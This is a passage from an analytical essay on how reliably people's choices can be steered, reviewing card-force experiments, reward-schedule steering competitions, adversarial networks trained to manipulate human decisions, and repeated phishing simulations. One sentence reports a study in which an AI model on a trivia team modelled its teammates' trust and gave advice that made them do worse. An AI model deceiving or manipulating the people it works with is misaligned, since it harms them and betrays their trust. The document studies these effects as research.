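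The 98% success rate comes from slightly generous counting. The researchers counted the 8% of people who named the target's twin, the card of the same value and colour, as having chosen the target. This is reasonable, since the twin wasn't in the deck, but about 90% named the exact card. They also left out three trials in which the magician made a mechanical error. An estimate of how often an influence succeeds should include the influencer's own mistakes, and if all three trials had failed, the rate would have been 95%.

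The effect was far weaker on a computer. Olson and colleagues showed 43 people rapid series of 26 cards, with the target visible for 150 milliseconds and the others for 20 to 70. People chose the target on 30% of trials. Olson and colleagues suggest that the effect was weaker because the computer version lacked the social setting of a magic trick, or because the timing was not ideal.

In *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?* (2013), Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues tried two forces on 31 people in a shopping mall. A riffle like the one in Vancouver worked on 14 of them (45%), and a force in which the spectator takes a card by hand worked on 17 (55%). When a force failed, the magician found the chosen card by sleight of hand, and no spectator noticed. The researchers then showed 20 people videos of riffles, and the viewers chose the card shown longest 21% of the time, compared with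 about 2% by chance.

A performer can also influence which card someone thinks of without showing them a deck. In *Influencing choices with conversational primes*, Pailhès and Kuhn (2020) studied a routine in which the performer's words and gestures hint at the three of diamonds while the spectator tries to imagine any card. Of 90 people, 16 (18%) thought of the three of diamonds, compared with none of 23 who watched the same performer without the hints. In a separate study with 240 people, 15% did. Pailhès and Kuhn call this technique less reliable than most forces and say magicians rarely use it.

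These rates are hard to compare because the number of rival cards differs. Under Luce's axiom, if the target has *w* times the weight of each of its *n* − 1 equally attractive rivals, people choose it with probability *w* / (*w* + *n* − 1). The gap in noise scales between the target and any one rival is the natural logarithm of *w*, and the table's last column gives this estimate. The bottom row comes from *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, in which people picked one of four cards in a row and 52% took the third from their left.

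| Experiment | Number of cards | Chose the target (%) | Implied gap (noise scales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues, live | 51 | 98 | 7.9 |
| Shalom and colleagues, live, card taken by hand | 52 | 55 | 4.1 |
| Shalom and colleagues, live, card chosen by eye | 52 | 45 | 3.7 |
| Shalom and colleagues, video | 49 | 21 | 2.5 |
| Olson and colleagues, computer | 26 | 30 | 2.4 |
| Pailhès and Kuhn, words and gestures | 52 | 18 | 2.4 |
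| Four cards in a row | 4 | 52 | 1.2 |

The 18% success rate was for a target with 51 alternatives. With only one alternative, the same gap of 2.4 noise scales would give a success rate of 92%. That calculation assumes that the hints worked a little on everyone. If they worked completely on 16% of people and not at all on the rest, the success rate with one alternative would be only 58%. Pailhès and Kuhn's data fit both accounts.

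Shalom and colleagues' videos also show how the need to stay hidden can limit an influence. Below 120 milliseconds, how long a card was visible had no effect on choices. Between 120 and 200 milliseconds, the chance of choosing a card rose almost tenfold, to about 10%, while people felt no less free. Above 200 milliseconds, the effect on choice was much stronger, but people said they felt forced.

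Detection did not limit reliability in the same way in Vancouver, where about nine in ten of those who took the target felt they had chosen freely. People may be less suspicious in a live encounter. On a scale from 0 (free) to 1 (forced), Shalom and colleagues' participants gave an average rating of 0.13 in the shopping mall and 0.46 in the laboratory.

### From the group's success rate to one person's

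Each person in Vancouver chose only once, and a single round of choices usually can't show how much any one person's choices would vary. But a group's expected success rate is the average of its members' probabilities of making the intended choice. Since no probability can be higher than 1, an average close to 1 means that nearly everyone's probability is close to 1 too.

If the true average is 98%, it falls two points short of 100. A person with a 50% chance of taking the target falls 50 points short, so even if everyone else was certain to take it, at most 4% of people can have been that unsure. By the same reasoning, at most 20% can have had a 90% chance or lower. The sample was small, though, and if the true average is 93%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, these figures rise to 14% and 70%. So the experiment is evidence that few people chose at random, but many could still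 have had a one in ten chance of resisting.

This is evidence against the claim that within-person variability always leaves an influence far from certain to work. It is also a real case of a choice that is easy to control but hard to predict, since people choose many different cards when no one influences them.

Lower success rates don't allow the same inference, but Shalom and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence. If some people were generally easy to influence and others were not, the two live forces should have worked on the same people. Both worked on 8 of the 31, close to the 7.7 we would expect if success with one were unrelated to success with the other. The group is too small to rule out a modest link, but the result gives no sign of a fixed class of gullible people.

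Each person who watched the videos chose a card many times. The standard error that Shalom and colleagues report implies that individuals' rates of choosing the longest-shown card typically differed from the average by about 9 percentage points. If a fifth of the viewers had always chosen that card and the rest never had, the typical difference would have been about 41 points. Most viewers must therefore have chosen it on some trials and not on others. Differences between the riffles caused part of this variation in each viewer's choices, so it isn't a pure measure of noise within the person.

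### Whether a card trick is a fair test

People in these experiments had no reason to care which card they took, so the magician had no strong preference to overcome. Someone trying to get another person to sell a house or leave a spouse would face much stronger preferences. Pailhès and Kuhn write that some principles behind card forces also work where people have stronger preferences, such as when choosing a holiday destination, but they give no success rates for such choices.

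There is some evidence that forces weaken when people take a choice more seriously. In the experiment with four cards in a row, telling people that they were making a decision made them less likely to take the target. If a reminder can weaken the influence, a real stake might weaken it further.

The magician in Vancouver also controlled what people could see. Olson and colleagues write that the target was probably the only card clearly visible. When they asked 61 of the people who took it why they chose it, 11 said they had clearly seen only one card. Pailhès and colleagues accordingly list this force both as a restriction and as a technique that makes one option stand out. Like the parent who takes the pony out of the shop, the magician mostly removed the alternatives instead of making the target more attractive, so the implied gap of 7.9 noise scales doesn't measure how much anyone liked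 the card.

Restricting someone's options still influences their choice, and influencers can often do it in ordinary life. A salesperson, for example, may show a customer only two of the ten models in stock. But an influencer who can only talk can't restrict the options of someone who already knows the alternatives, and the 98% figure doesn't measure how well that influencer would do.

Some of the people in Vancouver may have been trying to please. Several said afterwards that they had felt nervous and under pressure. The success rate stayed high when the researchers varied whether the magician was dominant or relaxed, how he dressed, and whether he or an assistant asked the questions. It is therefore less likely that people were obeying one imposing performer, but they may still have had a general wish to cooperate with a stranger's experiment.

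According to Pailhès and colleagues, the psychologist Geoff Cole raises a more basic objection, that many forces don't influence a decision at all. In the simplest case, every card in the deck is the same, so the spectator chooses freely and still gets the magician's card. Pailhès and colleagues accept the point and divide forces into those that act on the decision, which run a considerable risk of failure, and those that act only on the outcome, which guarantee the result.

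Outcome forces give no evidence about the control limit, because their success doesn't depend on the choice probability. The experiments in the table avoid this problem, since people named or picked the card themselves and the researchers counted those choices. But Cole's distinction is important for manipulation. A swindler who can swap the contract after the customer picks one doesn't need to influence the customer's choice, and can succeed however random that choice is.

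### Advantages that people fail to see

The control-limit formula treats the noise scale as fixed. But an influencer may create a large advantage for one option and still fail because the target doesn't notice it. Choices that include a dominated option test for this inattention, because picking that option is a mistake whatever a person's tastes.

*Violations of first-order stochastic dominance* (Williams, 2023) reports that people in earlier studies made dominated or inconsistent choices from under 10% to around 50% of the time, depending on the type of task, the setting and the complexity of the lotteries. Williams examined the choices of 140 students in several kinds of risky-choice task. They chose a dominated option about 10% of the time, but most of these were near misses, such as clicking slightly to the wrong side of a point on a line. About 1% were serious errors. Some students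 never chose a dominated option, while one chose them on 16 of 38 opportunities.

The serious errors give a rough upper estimate of the lapse rate. The students made 39 serious errors in the three tasks for which Williams counted them, and would have made about 603 if they had chosen at random throughout. If every serious error was a lapse, and people choose at random when they lapse, the students lapsed about 6% of the time. The 3.9% rate of inconsistency that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found on dominated pairs suggests a lower lapse rate, about 2%. With two options, lapse rates of 2% and 6% cap the control limit at 99% and 97%.

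People who don't understand the question seem to do much worse. *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, a re-analysis of the economist Ryan Oprea's experiment, found that 75% of the participants made errors on comprehension questions. These participants chose dominated options five to ten times as often as people in previous studies. Oprea replied that the re-analysis substantially overestimates how confused the participants were.

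Complexity can also make most people choose the worse option. In *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) offered online participants two lotteries with 20 tickets each. One had 18 tickets worth £96, one worth £14 and one worth £12. The other had 17 tickets worth £96, one worth £90 and two worth £12. The first is better, because if we rank each lottery's tickets from best to worst, every ticket in the first is worth at least as much as the ticket of the same rank in the second. Yet 68% chose the second. When the researchers split the prizes so that people could compare the lotteries ticket by ticket, only 18% chose it.

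The better lottery is worth only 40p more on average, and people overlooked this small advantage. Most of the mistakes were not random, which matters for an influencer. In a second experiment, 402 people answered the question twice without any training in between: 219 chose the worse lottery both times, 88 chose the better one both times and 95 switched. Another group also had to say which lottery was more likely to give a better result. Those who preferred the worse lottery nearly always named that one, so they weren't knowingly giving up money. A lesson in comparing the tickets reduced the error rate by only about 11 percentage points.

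Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues used the repeated answers to separate settled preferences from random errors, and estimated that people answered against their settled preferences 12% to 16% of the time. If that rate stayed the same and an influencer gave everyone a settled preference for one lottery, people would still choose it only 84% to 88% of the time. For an influence that depends on people working out a complicated comparison, this limit is much lower than the 97% to 99% that lapses alone would allow.

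The same problem appears with larger differences in value. In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt (2023) analysed a million decisions about 11,000 pairs of lotteries and built an index of complexity from features such as the number of possible prizes and how differently the two lotteries spread their prizes. From the simplest to the most complex problems, the share of people who chose the lottery with the lower average value rose by 35 to 39 percentage points. Some of them may have preferred that lottery because it was safer, but people also contradicted their own earlier answers more often on complex problems. Complexity explained 1.8 to 12.4 times as much of the variation in inconsistency and other signs of error as the estimated closeness in value did.

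In the formula, complexity can greatly increase the noise scale. Suppose that, for the same value gap, people choose the worse of two options 5% of the time when the comparison is simple and 42% of the time when it is complicated. The noise scale must then be about nine times as large in the complicated case. An influencer who had created a gap of three noise scales in the simple case would have a gap of only about a third of a noise scale in the complicated one. Complexity would weaken an honest offer in the same way, so that one almost everyone would have taken would be accepted only slightly more than half the time.

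## What experiments in steering repeated choices achieved

The magician in Vancouver needed one choice from each person and could keep the other cards almost out of sight. Researchers have also tried to steer people through a hundred choices in a row, using only small rewards and leaving both options open. Their best methods got people to pick the intended option about 70% of the time.

The task comes from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A participant chooses between two options 100 times, trying to collect as many rewards as possible. After each choice they learn whether the option they picked gave a reward, but not whether the other one would have. The designer decides before each choice which options will give a reward, and wants the participant to pick one option, the target, as often as possible. The designer must assign exactly 25 rewards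 to the target and 25 to the other option.

The designer therefore can't just reward the target and never the rival. But participants don't see a reward on an option they don't pick. A designer who can guess when a participant is about to choose the target can use up the rival's rewards on those trials, and save the target's rewards for trials when the participant will find them. The measure of success is the *target share*, the percentage of choices that go to the target, which is 50% for random choice.

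Dan and Loewenstein first tried the task on a simulated participant that follows *Q-learning*, a standard model of learning from reward. A Q-learner estimates each option's reward, updates that estimate whenever it tries the option, and usually chooses the option with the higher estimate. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed reward schedules satisfy the rules. A crude one, with the target's rewards on the first 25 trials and the rival's on the last 25, gave a target share of 55%. A schedule they optimised for the Q-learner gave 64%. A neural network that set each trial's rewards based on the learner's earlier choices reached 70%.

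### The Choice Engineering Competition

To see how well such designs work on people, Dan and Loewenstein invited other researchers to submit fixed schedules or programs that adapt to each participant. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that the organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited online. Each person faced a single design and earned one cent per reward.

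Shani-Narkiss and Amsalem entered both tracks. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, describes their fixed schedules. The pair put the target's rewards early, to create a good first impression, and hid or delayed the rival's. They also assumed that people seldom switch right after a win, so the next trial is a good place to hide a reward on the rival. Under their best fixed schedule, people chose the target about 64% of the time, which was not significantly different from the fixed-track winner's result.

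The researchers got the idea for their adaptive program, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), while testing the fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had worked out the logic. RaCaS rewards choices of the target in a pattern that participants can work out. It first rewards every second choice, then every third, fourth and fifth, before shortening the gaps again near the end. If the participant tries the rival, the pattern stops until they return to the target. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the program goes back to an easier pattern. It assigns most of the rival's rewards to trials on which the target is also rewarded, when a participant following the pattern is least likely to choose the rival, and leaves any remaining ones for the final trials.

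With RaCaS, 262 people chose the target 69.8% of the time, a higher share than any other entry achieved. Its two slightly different versions scored 70.4% and 69.2%. Participants earned about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random, and by the reported figures roughly three quarters of those rewards came from the target. People who chose the target between 40% and 60% of the time earned 28.

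Shani-Narkiss and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that people value regularity for its own sake, but accept that they can't separate this from a wish for control or a dislike of uncertainty. Their program also hid the rival's rewards while making the target's regular. Participants who tried the rival often found nothing there, so they had some reason to think it worse.

In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), the organisers, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, conclude that designs that used quantitative models of choice were the most successful. That is hard to reconcile with a win for RaCaS, which its makers based on a psychological hunch. The two claims could both be true if the organisers' conclusion is about the fixed schedules, which they had analysed in an earlier preprint.

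#### How much people differed

The share of choices that went to the target averaged 69.8% but varied widely between people. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a Cohen's *d* of 1.16, which is the distance of the average from 50% divided by the standard deviation between people. The standard deviation must therefore be about 17 percentage points. If individual shares followed a bell curve, about one person in eight would have chosen the target less than half the time.

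That spread is much wider than luck alone would produce if everyone had the same fixed probability of choosing the target. Someone who chose it with probability 0.7 on each of 100 independent trials would usually end within about 4.6 points of 70%. In the experiment, however, earlier choices affected later ones. A participant who happened to try the target early found the pattern, stuck with it and so saw little of the rival, which let the program hide more of the rival's rewards. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe this as a self-reinforcing loop. A few chance choices at the start could lead two people with identical dispositions to very different results.

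The effect also looks larger than it would for someone trying to influence a single choice. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast their result with an analysis that estimated the average effect of nudges (subtle changes to how a choice is presented) at a *d* of 0.04 after correcting for unpublished failures. But their own figure is based on averages over 100 choices, which removes most of the noise in each person's behavior. For a single choice with a 70% success rate, the same calculation gives a *d* of about 0.4.

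### Training an opponent on an imitation of people

RaCaS depended on its designers' insight into people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used machine learning to find a strategy automatically. Training a program directly on people would have taken far too many sessions, so they trained it on an imitation:

1. They took data from 484 people who had played the game against ordinary fixed schedules, and trained a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next choice. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one trial to the next, so its predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far in the session. Its output is a probability for each option.
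2. They froze this network and let it play the game, choosing at random according to its own probabilities.
3. They trained a second program, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a score. The adversary received a point each time the imitation chose the target. It could see the imitation's internal state, the trial number and how many rewards it had already assigned.
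4. They used the trained adversary on 157 new people. The imitation no longer chose anything, but it followed each person's choices and rewards so that the adversary could read a running summary of that person's history.

The 157 people chose the target option 70% of the time on average, almost the same share as RaCaS achieved. The model imitating human choices chose it 76.4% of the time. In a separate run, Dezfouli and colleagues trained an adversary against a Q-learner, which chose the target 73.4% of the time.

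In simulated sessions against the imitation of people, the adversary rewards the target several times in a row at the start. Once the imitation has settled on the target, the adversary assigns rewards to the rival, where they go unseen. It then rewards the target only occasionally, which saves rewards without changing the imitation's choices much. After a stray choice of the rival, it briefly rewards the target more often. In one session, the imitation tended to return to the target immediately after trying the rival without success. The adversary exploited this regularity by placing a reward on the rival directly after each such attempt, when the imitation was unlikely to choose the rival again.

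#### Provoking mistakes and winning trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on a test of self-control. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common kind, which made up 90%, but not for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and got no information about the person's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary mostly moved the rare shapes towards the end, when people make more errors, but it couldn't bunch them all there without making people alert. The analysis covered only people with fewer than 32 errors, so it provides little evidence about the most careless participants.

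Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect. Participants in this test know the right answer every time and don't have to guess, as they do in the reward game. The adversary also had far fewer ways to influence people, since it could neither reward them nor react to them.

In the third experiment, people played ten rounds of an investment game with the adversary. In each round a person received 20 units and could hand over some or all of them. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, returned generous amounts early on, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than one that repaid at random. A second adversary, trained to equalise earnings, left a smaller difference between the two players than random repayment did. Neither result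 gives a success rate for steering a particular choice. The first adversary's strategy is close to that of a con artist who pays out small winnings before taking the big stake. *Learning to Lie* reports that an AI assistant on a trivia team learned a model of how its three human teammates' trust changed, and used it to give advice that made the team do worse.

### Who resists

If some people are much harder to steer than others, an influencer would want to identify them before starting. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted recurrent networks with only four internal units to behaviour in the two-option game and the key-pressing test. They then looked for *attractors*, states that a network settles into if the same event, such as choosing a particular option and getting no reward, keeps happening.

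In ordinary play, the network's log-odds of choosing that option again settled at −0.24, a probability of about 44%, while under adversarial rewards they settled at +1.11, or about 75%. George and colleagues conclude that adversaries change how people respond to events in general, and don't just win individual trials. In the two-option game, this would mean that steered people tend to stay with an unrewarding option they would normally begin to abandon. But these settling points, called attractors, describe what a fitted model would do after endless repetition of one event, which few participants experience.

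Susceptibility to steering correlated with the baseline attractor at *r* = −0.60, so people who started out leaning away from the option tended to move more. The 36% of subjects who resisted were close to indifferent at baseline. The correlation accounts for 36% of the variation in susceptibility (*r*² = 0.36), so an influencer who chose targets by their baseline attractor would do better than chance but would often be wrong.

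Part of the correlation may also come from how susceptibility was calculated. Susceptibility fell by 0.86 log-odds units for each unit increase in the baseline. If susceptibility means the change from baseline, the slope would be close to −1 if everyone ended in roughly the same place wherever they started. Errors in estimating the baseline would push the slope in the same direction, because someone whose baseline was underestimated by chance would seem to have moved further.

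The resistance of nearly indifferent people may be surprising, since someone torn between two lotteries needs only a small improvement in one of them to choose it. One possible explanation is that the resistant subjects looked indifferent because they clicked back and forth without much regard to the rewards, not because they weighed the offers and found them equally good. No schedule of rewards would move such people far, so the randomness of their choices would have protected them from manipulation. George and colleagues' correlation is compatible with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

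### Why the target share stopped at 70%

At least three things besides human randomness helped keep the target option's share of choices at 70% rather than 100%: the limited budget of rewards, errors in the designer's model of the person, and stable differences between people.

#### The reward budget and the noise

A learner without noise would hardly be affected by the budget. Suppose it starts with both estimates at zero, always picks the option with the higher estimate, and tosses a coin when they are equal. On the crude schedule that got Dan and Loewenstein's Q-learner to pick the target only 55% of the time, this learner makes one wrong choice on average before it first picks the target. The reward then raises the target's estimate above zero. Later unrewarded choices shrink that estimate but never bring it back to zero, so the learner never tries the rival again. It picks the target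 about 99 times in 100 and receives none of the rival's rewards, which all come at the end of the session.

For a noisy chooser, the budget matters a lot. Suppose a person's choices follow the logit formula with each option's average payoff as its value, the target pays one cent on a quarter of the occasions when they choose it, and they find none of the rival's rewards. The value gap is then 0.25 cents, and a target share of 70% implies a noise scale of about 0.3 cents. The target share would rise to 97% if the designer could reward the target every time, which would widen the gap to a full cent, or if the budget stayed the same and the person's noise scale were four times smaller.

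We can't divide the missing points between the budget and noise, because removing either would recover nearly all of them. We can infer only the ratio of the value gap to the noise scale from people's choices, so a low target share may mean that they choose erratically or just that they care little about one cent.

The game also gives people a reason to explore, as the Horizon Task does, and those who divided their choices evenly in the competition earned more. Exploration doesn't hinder a con artist who needs only one signature, because the victim isn't trying different contracts to see which pays best.

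#### Errors in the model of the person

Steering worked much less well when it was designed for the wrong kind of learner. The table gives target shares for simulated choosers. Dan and Loewenstein optimised their mismatched designs for CATIE, a rival model of how people choose, and then used them on a Q-learner. Dezfouli and colleagues swapped their two adversaries, so that each played against an imitation of the other's usual opponent.

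| Design | Chooser | Planned for this chooser (%) | Planned for another (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and Loewenstein, fixed | Q-learner | 64 | 53 |
| Dan and Loewenstein, adaptive | Q-learner | 70 | 52 |
| Dezfouli and colleagues, adaptive | Imitation of Q-learners | 73.8 | 55.2 |
| Dezfouli and colleagues, adaptive | Imitation of people | 76.4 | 58.1 |

The adaptive designs lost more effectiveness than the fixed one when their model was wrong, presumably because an adaptive program relies on its model at every step. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, an adaptive program with a poor model did worse than the crude schedule.

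Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did 6.4 points worse against real people than against the imitation of people, a far smaller drop than in the mismatched cases. They suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those in the test. A more general problem with the method is that the imitation learned from ordinary reward schedules and may predict poorly on the unusual ones the adversary creates. The researchers kept the network small to limit this problem.

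A model that predicts people's choices well one at a time can still imitate them poorly over a whole session. An adversary trains on whole sessions that the model generates by itself, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, by having it play a two-option game on its own. One option paid 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped halfway through. Centaur's choices didn't match human behaviour. An adversary trained against such a model could learn to exploit habits that people don't have.

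The 6.4 points probably don't capture the full effect of model errors, because some errors make the network's choices look random. Suppose a person always alternates between the options after two losses in a row, but the network hasn't learned this. It will predict about 60% for one option, and when it plays the game itself, it will choose at random with those odds. The adversary then trains against a chooser that is more random than the person. A better model might have raised the score against the imitation as well as the score against people.

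#### Differences between people

Dezfouli and colleagues' simulated Q-learners all had the same settings, so they had no stable differences. The adversary scored 73.8% against the imitation of them and 73.4% against the real Q-learner, so the imitation was also nearly perfect for this purpose. Two of the four causes were therefore almost absent, yet the adversary still fell more than 26 points short of 100%. Noise and the budget together must account for most of that shortfall, though the adversary may also have missed the best strategy, which would explain some of it.

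The 17-point spread under RaCaS doesn't show how much people differ in lasting ways, because it also includes the snowballing effects of early luck and each person played only once. If the same people played again, the correlation between their two target shares would separate lasting differences from luck. A correlation of 0.8 would mean that about 80% of the variance reflected differences that lasted from one session to the next. A correlation near zero would mean that people who resisted in one session were no more likely than others to resist in the next.

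### What would isolate the noise

Researchers could test the effect of noise in a simulation by reducing one learner's noise in steps and training a new adversary at each step, with the budget fixed at 25 rewards per option. Each step needs a new adversary because one trained against an erratic learner would have the wrong model of a steadier one. Repeating the series with larger budgets would show how much extra reward it takes to make up for a given amount of noise. The published simulations can't show this because they compare different kinds of learner.

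Experimenters can measure the randomness in a person's choices by repeating a situation, as Wang and Wilson did with their slot machines, but they can't reduce it. A steering experiment could dictate the first ten choices and their outcomes, then let the participant choose freely, and repeat the same opening in a later session. If someone picks the target with probability 0.9 after that opening, their two free choices should differ 18% of the time. Such a difference couldn't come from the designer's strategy, the budget or stable differences between people, because all three would be the same both times.

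People learn between sessions, however, and someone who realised in the first that the rewards followed a pattern might look for one in the second. Spicer and colleagues' participants also became more consistent with practice. An experimenter would need several sessions, with openings in different orders, to separate learning from noise.

### What a designer gains by reacting

A designer can offset some of the effect of noise by responding to a person's choices as they make them. Suppose a participant feels settled on half of the trials and restless on the other half. They pick the rival 10% of the time when settled and 50% when restless, which averages to 30%. A fixed schedule that ignores mood will reveal 7.5 of the rival's 25 rewards on average. A program that can infer the mood from recent choices will place all 25 on settled trials and reveal only 2.5 on average.

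In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, going from the best fixed schedule to the adaptive one raised the target share for the Q-learner from 64% to 70%, closing about a sixth of the gap to 100%. The simulations used a single type of learner with known settings, so the gain came from responding to that learner's particular run of choices and rewards, not from identifying the type of learner.

Among people, RaCaS improved on the best fixed schedules by a similar amount. This gain is harder to interpret, because an adaptive program can also adjust to lasting differences between people, and because RaCaS relied on a kind of pattern that fixed schedules can't offer. Under a fixed schedule, a participant who strays from the target for a few trials loses their place in the pattern.

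The program can react to a random choice only after it happens. Even when the participant in the example is settled, they pick the rival one time in ten, and the program can't predict from their earlier choices which time that will be. It can respond by rewarding the target more often for a few trials, but it can't undo the stray choice. A few such losses hardly matter in a game of 100 choices, but reacting afterwards doesn't help an influencer who needs one particular choice to go the right way.

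## Repeated attempts and large numbers of people

An influence that fails nine times in ten looks harmless, but whoever uses it may be able to try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.1, this comes to 19% after two attempts, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty.

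The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to yield. Suppose instead that half the people never yield, and the other half yield to each attempt with probability 0.2. The first attempt still succeeds with 10% of people, but ten attempts succeed with only about 45% (half of 1 − 0.8^10), and no number of attempts can succeed with more than 50%. If one person in ten always yields and the rest never do, the first attempt succeeds with 10% of people and later attempts don't persuade anyone else.

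For a given success rate on the first attempt, stable differences between people always lower the share who eventually yield, because the easy targets give in early and later attempts fall on those who resist. Variability within a person therefore makes them more likely to yield over many attempts, even though it can protect them on a single occasion. Someone who refuses nine times in ten, depending on how the offer strikes them that day, will probably accept eventually, unlike someone who would refuse on any day.

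An influencer can also use refusals to decide when to give up. In the half-and-half group, a person who has refused ten times has a 90% chance of being someone who never yields, and an eleventh attempt has only a 2% chance of success.

### Phishing emails sent to the same staff

Many employers run a similar experiment on their staff by sending them fake phishing emails to see who clicks. Phishing emails are fraudulent messages meant to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password.

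Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The rounds used ten different emails, which employees received in one of four orders. The researchers randomly assigned employees to see either an error page (the control group) or one of four kinds of training page after clicking.

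Click rates depended heavily on the email. They were 1.8% for a fake password notice and 30.8% for a fake change to the vacation policy. In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth month, 56% had clicked at least once, and hundreds of people who had not clicked on the first seven emails clicked on the last one.

The figures on repeat clickers show how much the employees differed. On average, they clicked on about 0.95 of the eight emails, or 12%. The table compares them with three imaginary workforces that have the same average, assuming that all emails are equally tempting and nobody learns. The second and third workforces were constructed to match the 56%, so only the other columns test how well those two fit the employees.

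| Workforce | Clicked at least once (%) | Twice (%) | Three times (%) | Four times (%) | At least once in 50 emails (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone clicks with probability 0.12 | 64 | 24 | 6 | 0.9 | over 99 |
| A quarter never click, the rest click with probability 0.16 | 56 | 28 | 9 | 2.0 | 74 |
| Probabilities spread smoothly around 0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.08 | 56 | 25 | 10 | 3.1 | 94 |
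| Ho and colleagues' employees | 56 | 26 | 10 | 3.5 | – |

If all employees had been equally likely to click, more of them would have clicked once and fewer would have clicked four times than did. A model in which click probability varies smoothly across employees fits best. Under that model, only about one employee in twenty would have a click probability below 2%, so hardly anyone would be immune. However, eight emails are too few to rule out a small group who never click, and the forecasts for fifty emails assume that nobody becomes warier.

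An earlier study, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), found a similar pattern at lower click rates. It followed 14,733 employees of one company who received eight fake emails over 15 months. They clicked on 5.67% of the emails. If they had all been equally likely to click, 37% would have clicked at least once and 7% at least twice, but the actual figures were 32% and 10%. Employees differed in how likely they were to click partly because the experiment showed some groups warnings above suspicious emails, and those groups clicked much less.

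Neither study shows that the people who clicked late did so by chance. Nearly every email was new to the person who received it, and an employee might reliably click on anything about holidays and ignore anything about passwords. An attacker who keeps changing the email benefits from such fixed weaknesses as well as from chance. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to send the same email twice. One group at UC San Diego Health did get the same fake document-signing request in months 2 and 8, but Ho and colleagues report only that leaving out the second mailing didn't change their statistical results.

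Some criminals do repeat the same request. An Australian Cyber Security Centre advisory (2025) describes how a group known as Scattered Spider sent employees one login prompt after another until they pressed "Accept". Security specialists call this "multi-factor authentication (MFA) fatigue", which suggests that the prompts wear people down. If so, each prompt is more likely to succeed than the last, and the formula for independent attempts underestimates the danger.

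### What one attempt does to the next

People who have just fallen for a fake email are more likely to fall for the next one, though most do not. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 rounds of fake emails that a large research university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not clicked.

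The difference between 20.0% and 9.3% could mean that some people are always easier to fool, or that being fooled makes people easier to fool. Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click by itself raises the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They attribute 85% to 90% of the persistence in a simple analysis to stable differences between people, but that figure comes from the low end of the range. At the high end, stable differences and the researchers' other corrections together explain only about 40%.

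One click may encourage another because the employees landed on a friendly training page and lost nothing, so some may have concluded that clicking was safe. The effect was about 11 points when both emails used the same persuasion tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and about 4 points when they had none in common. Losing real money would probably teach people that clicking is dangerous, although victims of a con artist who pays out small winnings first also see nothing bad happen at the start.

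Other studies report that people become warier. *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions*, which covers 2.9 million simulated emails at six institutions, found lower odds of clicking after repeated campaigns. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that the share of unsafe responses among more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies fell from 8.5% to 4.2% within a year. It also reports that about 70% of employees who fell for one email never fell for another, and attributes this to the training they received after the first mistake.

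That 70% is weak evidence of learning. Employees responded unsafely to 5.1% of the emails and received at most ten each. Even without any learning, if everyone had a constant 5.1% chance of falling for each of ten emails, 78% of those who fell at all would have done so only once. The fall in the overall rate is better evidence, but there was no untrained comparison group, and the emails differed greatly in difficulty. In Ho and colleagues' experiment, which had a control group, trained employees clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Staff may also just learn to recognise the tests. Click rates can fall when employers reuse familiar templates, without people becoming better prepared for unfamiliar attacks, according to *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* (Pogorelec, 2026), a news report on a security company's data.

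Repeated attempts would work much less well if each refusal made people more suspicious. Suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 and every refusal halves the chance of success next time. Ten attempts would then succeed with 19% of people, instead of the 65% expected if the chance stayed at 0.1, and further attempts would add almost nothing. The employees in San Diego showed no sign of such strong suspicion, but the fake emails they received came a month apart on different subjects, so avoiding one gave them little reason to distrust the next. People can more easily recognise a repeated attempt when the same salesman returns to their door.

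### New targets and whole crowds

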